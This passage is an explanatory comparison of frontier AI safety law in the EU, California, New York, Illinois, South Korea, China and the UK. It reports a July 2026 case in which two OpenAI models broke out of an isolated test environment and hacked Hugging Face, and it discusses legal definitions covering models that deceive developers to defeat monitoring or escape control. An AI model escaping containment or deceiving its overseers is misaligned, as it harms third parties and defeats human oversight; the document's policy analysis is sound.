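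The distinction is reasonable. A hospital buying an AI diagnostic tool may deal with several authorities and a standard that does not exist yet, while the developer of a systemic-risk model deals mainly with the AI Office and had a detailed Code before its duties began. That developer has usually also paid for an enormous training run, so the cost of writing a report is unlikely to stop it from competing. Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for the pause. The complaint is stronger for a small company whose model took just over 10²³ FLOP to train, though the company only has to provide documents and may avoid half of those by publishing its model openly.

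Delay can also hurt the people the law is meant to protect. The Commission could not fine anyone during the first year, and developers of some older models have another year to comply. A transition gives companies time to prepare, but AI developers replace their best models so often that many may be off the market before the Commission finishes its first full investigation of one. Emergency measures help only if officials already have evidence of a breach.

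Critics who want stronger rules can point to the AI Office's dependence on the companies. The developer chooses most of its tests, runs them and reports the results. The Code calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. The public may see only summaries. A company would have several opportunities to hide a disappointing test result on biological weapons.

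The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also invites companies that build on a model to report suspected breaches by its provider. A European maker of study software could complain, for example, if its supplier refused to explain the model's limits. Such customers would know little about secret weapons tests, but the supplier's employees might know more, and they can write to the AI Office anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. Officials who receive a credible tip can ask for the weights and run the test themselves.

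That is a good reply if the AI Office has enough people who can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. The requests of August 2026 relied on the companies' own answers, so they are little evidence of whether it does. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but it doesn't specify a budget or number of staff, and the money still depends on the ordinary budget.

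## What do American states and the federal government require?

Congress has passed no law on the catastrophic risks of AI models, so an American developer's safety duties come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same text. They require a developer to publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three laws lets officials order a dangerous model off the market, a power the European Commission has.

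### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt was much stricter. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after heavy lobbying by the technology industry, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon. It also required yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and checks by data-centre operators on customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

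Newsom objected that SB 1047, by targeting only the largest and most expensive models, might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The compute threshold stayed the same, so Newsom had evidently accepted that a law could begin with the largest models. The legislature addressed his objection only in its findings, where it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

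The duties changed much more. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on release, no compulsory audit and no duty on data centres. A developer could release a model with an unreasonable risk of mass death without breaching SB 53 if its published plan allowed the release and the developer described the risk honestly.

### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it never finishes. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

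The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
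- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down several hospitals and 60 patients die. The case fits the definition if the model ran the attack on its own, but probably doesn't if the criminals directed it step by step, because humans then supervised the attack and the clause on expert help covers only weapons. Japan's outline and the EU's Code of Practice include ordinary criminal hacking with an AI model's help. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so they have the same gap.

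### A plan the state can enforce

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models used only internally.

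SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of the ten. For example, a company must describe how it "approaches" the use of outside testers, but it could say that it hardly ever uses them. Once the company has published its framework, however, it must comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company that broke one of its White House commitments of 2023 risked little more than embarrassment, but SB 53 makes much the same promise enforceable if it appears in the framework.

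This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. The attorney general could check a commitment to 500 hours of biological red-teaming before each release, but would have almost nothing to check if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing. Publicity encourages companies to promise more, since customers and journalists can see which company has the vaguest plan. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise.

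### What California gets to know

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this information in the system card that leading developers already publish with a new model, so the requirement adds little work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

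Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. EU law does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so California may learn of a danger in an unreleased model when the EU's AI Office does not.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it looks. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

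1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

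Only the deception clause in California's definition of an incident applies before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could guide amateurs through making a nerve agent, the developer would not have to report the theft alone to California. Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have five days to report it. According to its findings, the legislature wanted early warning of "emerging risks", but the definition serves that aim poorly.

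Incident reports stay confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names.

### Employees and penalties

SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a developer's premises or test its models, so the state may depend on employees to learn what a company has not disclosed. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

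Under California's SB 53, a safety researcher who sues over her dismissal must show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer outside the safety team who found the same problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a company of similar size €15 million. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents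 and publish basic transparency reports.

### New York's shorter clock

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill but ended up much like California's law. MultiState explains that the version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

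Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators passed as a separate amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed the original text before it took effect and replaced it with one based closely on SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts. Many descriptions of RAISE from 2025 therefore list duties that are not in the final law.

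The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A company that suspected its model had caused deaths could not spend two weeks confirming it before reporting. The act copies California's four kinds of incident, so developers will have to report the same events to New York, but sooner.

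New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to run the scheme. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement names the company's owners and three people who will answer official questions, and the company must renew it every two years. Developers share the cost of the office, and one that operates without a statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. This penalty is very small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but officials can use the statements to identify which companies the law covers and whom to contact.

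The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run, because the office can consider requiring further reports or publications, such as information about what happened after an incident, without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

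### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois joined the other two states in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and penalties. It also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which the other two states' laws do not, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

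The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of using experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor examines all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid notes or copies.
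3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The auditor checks compliance, not whether a model is safe. If a company's framework promises only light testing for biological hazards, the company should pass if it does that testing. The audit is still valuable because it addresses the main weakness in SB 53. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, but needs some way to find out about the violation.

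Officials may have trouble seeing the full audit report. The act gives them access on request, subject to the same redactions companies can make for trade secrets and security. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. A developer that wanted to hide a serious failing would have a reason to read the access clause as giving officials only the redacted version.

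| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
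| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### California prepares its auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI systems. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as competent to assess an AI system's risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition, covering expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A recognised organisation reports its methods to the state each year and can lose its status if, for instance, it misrepresents its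 findings.

An audit gives a developer little legal protection. If someone sues the developer over harm from a model, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. This seems right, because if audits gave immunity, developers would have a strong reason to look for the least demanding auditor.

Earlier, according to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the standards itself. It would have set minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards for systems that did substantially better. The enacted bill leaves the agency to identify existing standards and consult widely, so California will recognise competent examiners without deciding how safe a model must be.

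AB 1405 regulates the auditors more strictly. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgment. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants can avoid some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

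California's two laws should make it easier to choose a competent AI auditor, a difficulty BSA raised about Japan's 2024 draft. But Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors of frontier developers will probably start work without it.

### The case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, about this and other incidents, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced.

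Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleged that the company had misled the public about its precautions and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

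CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses of every kind. Judging by those reported grounds, the suit does not enforce SB 53, which expressly leaves such remedies in place.

The wording of SB 53 suggests why Bonta might prefer the older laws. A hack that injures nobody and costs much less than $1 billion counts as a critical safety incident only under the clause on deception. To use that clause, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, and that their behaviour revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might answer that the attack happened during an evaluation, although the clause exempts only evaluations designed to draw out deception. Bonta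 could more easily argue that OpenAI had broken its framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty under SB 53 would then be at most $1 million per violation. In the present suit, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

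A state can try this without a frontier AI law. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida, which is not one of the three states with such a law, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight. If courts accept such claims, general law will impose a stronger duty of care than SB 53 does. But companies and the public won't know what that duty involves until judges rule, which may take years. SB 53 could still help the state in these cases, because a company's published framework is useful evidence of the precautions it considered necessary.

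### Orders and promises in Washington

The federal government came closest to imposing a binding duty in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. The reports would cover training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the protection of weights and the results of red-teaming. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office and revoked the order.

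The states adopted the order's compute threshold. They also had good reason to impose duties by statute, because a new governor cannot cancel a statute on the first day in office.

Trump and his allies tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relied on lawsuits by the US Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding. It did not deter New York, whose RAISE Act was the first major state AI law after the order, or Illinois, which followed seven months later.

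An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicted with federal law or unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. The first argument is difficult to make while Congress has passed no law on the subject. Losing broadband money is a more immediate threat, especially to poorer states.

Trump's alternative was the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it. They promised "robust internal controls", and the accord provides for an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the accord.

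The accord does not authorise any official to penalise a company that ignores it, but it might gain some legal force indirectly. If a company copied the accord's promises into a safety framework under SB 53, the attorney general could enforce them. A company that advertised controls it did not have might also face a claim of deceiving the public, which is part of Bonta's case against OpenAI.

Some members of Congress want to require much more. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In September 2026, Bonta and a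 bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately.

### One national rule or several state laws

The usual complaint about state laws is that they create what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls an "emerging patchwork". A developer that operates nationwide will have to deal with three state agencies, two ordinary deadlines for reporting incidents and two sets of fees, and other states may add less compatible requirements. Another objection is democratic. A company is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so California's legislators partly decide what people in Texas can use. A nerve agent attack is also a matter of national security, for which the federal government has weapons scientists and intelligence agencies that a state emergency office cannot match.

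The national security objection is much stronger than the paperwork objection. The three laws share their definitions, their compute and revenue thresholds and most of their text. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois largely followed it. A company can publish one framework in all three states and file every incident report within 72 hours. The Illinois audit is an additional cost, but a company with $500 million in revenue should be able to afford it.

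State officials also reply that they acted because Congress did not. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. When Newsom signed that bill and AB 1405, he said that AI demanded "sustained action from every level of government", as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports. These officials have an interest in defending their own laws, but the failed moratorium supports their account, because it would have stopped the states from regulating for ten years without creating any federal safety duty.

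All three states allow a federal standard to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its own act more broadly, but only if that standard also required independent audits. A federal law that required only incident reports would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in force, unless Congress expressly overrode it.

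## How do South Korea, China and the United Kingdom treat the same developers?

South Korea requires a company such as OpenAI to appoint a local representative and tell users when they are dealing with AI. It would also impose safety duties if the company's systems met strict criteria. China would require the company to register ChatGPT with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The United Kingdom has no law specifically for developers of frontier models, but it asks them to let government scientists test their models.

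### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly merged many competing bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and startups. Article 32 sets out the duties for the most powerful systems (translated in full in Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister.

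Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, links Article 32 to the declarations governments adopted at the 2023 Bletchley Park and 2024 Seoul AI summits. He also says it was partly inspired by SB 1047, the strict Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The Korean article is much looser than that bill. It does not explicitly forbid the release of a dangerous model or require an outside audit, and it sets no deadline for reporting an accident.

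Officials fill in the details at three lower levels, according to the American law firm Baker Botts, which worked from the drafts. A presidential decree sets the thresholds, ministerial notices specify what companies must document and when they must file it, and guidelines offer methods, checklists and forms. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer could test for biological hazards with a different method, but it would have to persuade the ministry that the method satisfied the notice.

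The decree applies Article 32 only to systems that meet three conditions, as ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) explains:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total;
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three, so Article 32 does not cover a dangerous system trained with less computation than the threshold. For example, it would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if that model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission could designate even a much smaller one.

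### Has any model met the test?

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This is a little surprising given the estimates Park cites from the research organisation Epoch AI, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶. No Korean model came close to these figures, though Park warns that such estimates are speculative.

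The government may have doubted the estimates, or thought that newer models had overtaken these two, or that neither posed a large enough risk to life, safety or rights. Each explanation points to a weakness in the test, because outsiders can only estimate training compute unless the developer discloses it, and the other two conditions give officials wide discretion. American developers have released more capable models since January, so the government's view may be out of date, but ZDNet Korea's mid-November account of the rules names no model that meets the test.

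The Act's other category with demanding requirements, "high-impact AI", covers systems used in listed areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and loans. The ministry's guidelines largely limit it to systems that work without human intervention. According to The Korea Herald, the government thought that no service in the country qualified yet, though highly automated cars might later.

For most foreign developers, the immediate duties therefore concern transparency. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for American exporters, advises companies to prepare notices in Korean and labels for AI-generated material. A company must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. A logo on the screen may be enough while a picture stays inside the service, but a picture that users can download needs a watermark or an equivalent label.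 If the picture could pass for a real photograph, people must be able to recognise the label themselves. These duties may help someone who receives a faked video of a politician, but they do not address the risk of a model writing attack software for criminals.

### Who is responsible for what

Park reads the ministry's rules as applying Article 32's safety duties only to businesses that develop AI, although the Act uses a broader term that also includes companies offering services based on someone else's model. On this reading, a downstream integrator such as Benesse would not be subject to those duties.

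The Korean rules for high-impact AI are less clear. Park gives the example of a developer that makes hiring software, a reseller that supplies it and a company that uses it to choose staff. EU law places duties on the hiring company and protects the job applicant. The Korean ministry treats the hiring company as a user, so the developer and the reseller owe most of their duties to that company and few to the applicant.

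The ministry adopted this reading to spare ordinary businesses the cost of compliance, but doing so shifted some of their work to developers. Under its guidelines, a developer should monitor a high-impact system in operation, gather feedback and provide training. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights cannot do this, because it doesn't know who is running the model. Park adds that the guidelines leave unclear whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact rules. For example, OpenAI might not know whether it would acquire duties if a Korean company built fully automated hiring software on one of its models.

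### A local contact and a small fine

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four criteria:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $660 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) |
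| Average daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year | 1 million |
| Record under the Act | A fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order |

These criteria do not depend on training compute. OpenAI and Google met them in January 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). At the time, the government thought that none of their models had to meet the safety duties. The representative submits the results of safety work where Article 32 applies and handles requests for the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact.

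If the ministry suspects that a company has neglected its duties on safety, labelling or high-impact AI, the law allows it to demand data, visit the company's premises and examine its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

Accounts differ on when the ministry can impose the fine. The Korea Herald reports that it can do so only after a company ignores an order. Future of Privacy Forum, which goes through the articles, says the ministry can also fine a company for failing to give the required notices about AI or failing to appoint a representative. On both accounts, a developer that ran no safety tests could not be fined for that until it disobeyed an order. The penalty for breaching the Korean safety duty is therefore indirect, as it would be under Japan's planned amendment.

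The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it would generally neither investigate nor fine companies. The International Trade Administration and Park both mention an exception for serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry is therefore unlikely to investigate a developer merely for an inadequate risk assessment before January 2027, and it may extend the grace period.

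### Too weak or too early?

When the South Korean government published the draft decree in November 2025, before the rules took effect, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while businesses said it would harm Korea's competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Earlier that year, a group of legislators had proposed postponing the regulatory parts for three years, but the bill did not win support in committee.

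Both complaints have some merit. The civil society groups were right about the frontier tier, because its safety duty covers no model and so protects nobody. But companies incurred costs from the labelling rules and from working out which category they belonged to. The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* quotes Lim Jung-wook, co-head of a Korean startup association, who described "a bit of resentment" at having to go first.

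Legislators are already trying to amend the Act, and introduced nine bills to do so in the six weeks to 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). A bill from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would require companies to define in advance what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems.

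Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest to filling the gap in Article 32, because it would let officials designate a model based on its dangers. But officials would need to know about those dangers, and a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to send the ministry its test results.

The amendments that parliament has passed deal with other matters. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, changes due to take effect on 21 July 2026 encourage public bodies to buy AI and add job seekers, farmers and fishers to the groups entitled to help in using it.

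### China's registration system

China has no general AI law. A group of scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks the state is unlikely to adopt it. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issues rules with other agencies for particular kinds of service. The most important of these for developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

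The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI but do not offer it to the public there. DeepSeek can therefore train a model and use it in its own laboratory without registering it under the measures, but it needs clearance before putting a chatbot online.

Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover ordinary public chatbots. The company tests its own model and sends the regulator's provincial office a report, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials try the service themselves and pass the file to the national regulator. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence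 because a company cannot lawfully launch a service without completing it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the officials look for. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and also including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer and no more than 5% of those in a set it should answer.

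The limit on needless refusals is sensible, and Japan's officials might adopt it in their guidelines. But the Chinese test mixes public safety with political censorship. A chatbot can fail for discussing a forbidden episode in Chinese history, and passing shows little about whether it could help a competent chemist make a nerve agent.

### Labels and artificial companions

Two later sets of Chinese rules also concern services. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with hidden data in the file, and with visible or audible labels where the content might mislead people. Platforms that distribute the content must check for these labels. China's labelling system is therefore broader than South Korea's, which does not regulate platforms merely for carrying generated material.

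China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover products that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users, such as artificial friends or lovers. The regulator's draft of December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily and have a human take over if someone clearly threatened suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

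Those thresholds measure popularity, and the main Chinese rules for generative AI do not use training compute or parameter counts to decide who has duties. A small model in a popular chatbot may therefore face more scrutiny than a huge one sold only to factories. This makes sense for a state that worries about what large numbers of people read, but popularity is a poor guide to danger, both here and in Japan's user test.

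### Weapons and loss of control in Chinese rules

In the standard of February 2024, Chinese regulators ask providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or change themselves, and to the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But the standard sets no test, limit or reporting duty for these more extreme dangers.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, goes further by recommending precautions against AI escaping human control and against the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, although The News International lists it among China's laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety, but does not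 specifically require developers to test for either danger.

A Chinese developer that passed the usual content tests and then released model weights capable of guiding terrorists would not have broken any rule written for that danger, although criminal law would still apply if it knowingly helped them. China's regulators have strong powers over services offered to the public and could order changes once they noticed a problem, so the gap is mainly in what they require companies to look for.

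### The United Kingdom's tests by agreement

In its 2023 white paper, the British government chose to regulate the outcomes of AI in particular settings. It promised not to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies" (quoted in Park). Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would look at diagnostic software and the financial regulator at automated loans. None of them was responsible for a frontier model before anyone used it.

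The UK government instead set up the AI Safety Institute to study those models. It announced the institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its technical specialists test models for abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, inspect a company or delay a release. South Korea's AI Basic Act does at least provide for that country's institute, in Article 12, according to the headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

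Voluntary access has worked unevenly. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release, despite their promises around the summit. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it early access, and it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

These tests gave British officials an expert examination of a foreign model for severe dangers before release, which the Korean and Chinese rules do not guarantee. Developers may also be franker with scientists who cannot fine them. But the developer decides which model to share, when to share it and how much time the testers get. A company that feared an embarrassing result could decline, and the public might never learn of the request.

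### The bill that has not arrived

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election, which it won, promised to change this with binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it named no AI bill.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate in 2025 to make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence. No bill appeared, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported that they now wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year.

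The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator to address severe risks to human rights. Its recommendation does not bind the government.

A single regulator would help people whose problem falls under more than one existing regulator, such as a job applicant rejected by software that also misused her medical data. But a comprehensive law would have to settle disputes about privacy, employment and perhaps copyright, and wanting a broader bill has already delayed British legislation once. If ministers mainly want to stop a developer from releasing a model that can help make biological weapons, a short law giving UK AISI access to the few most capable models would be much easier to pass.

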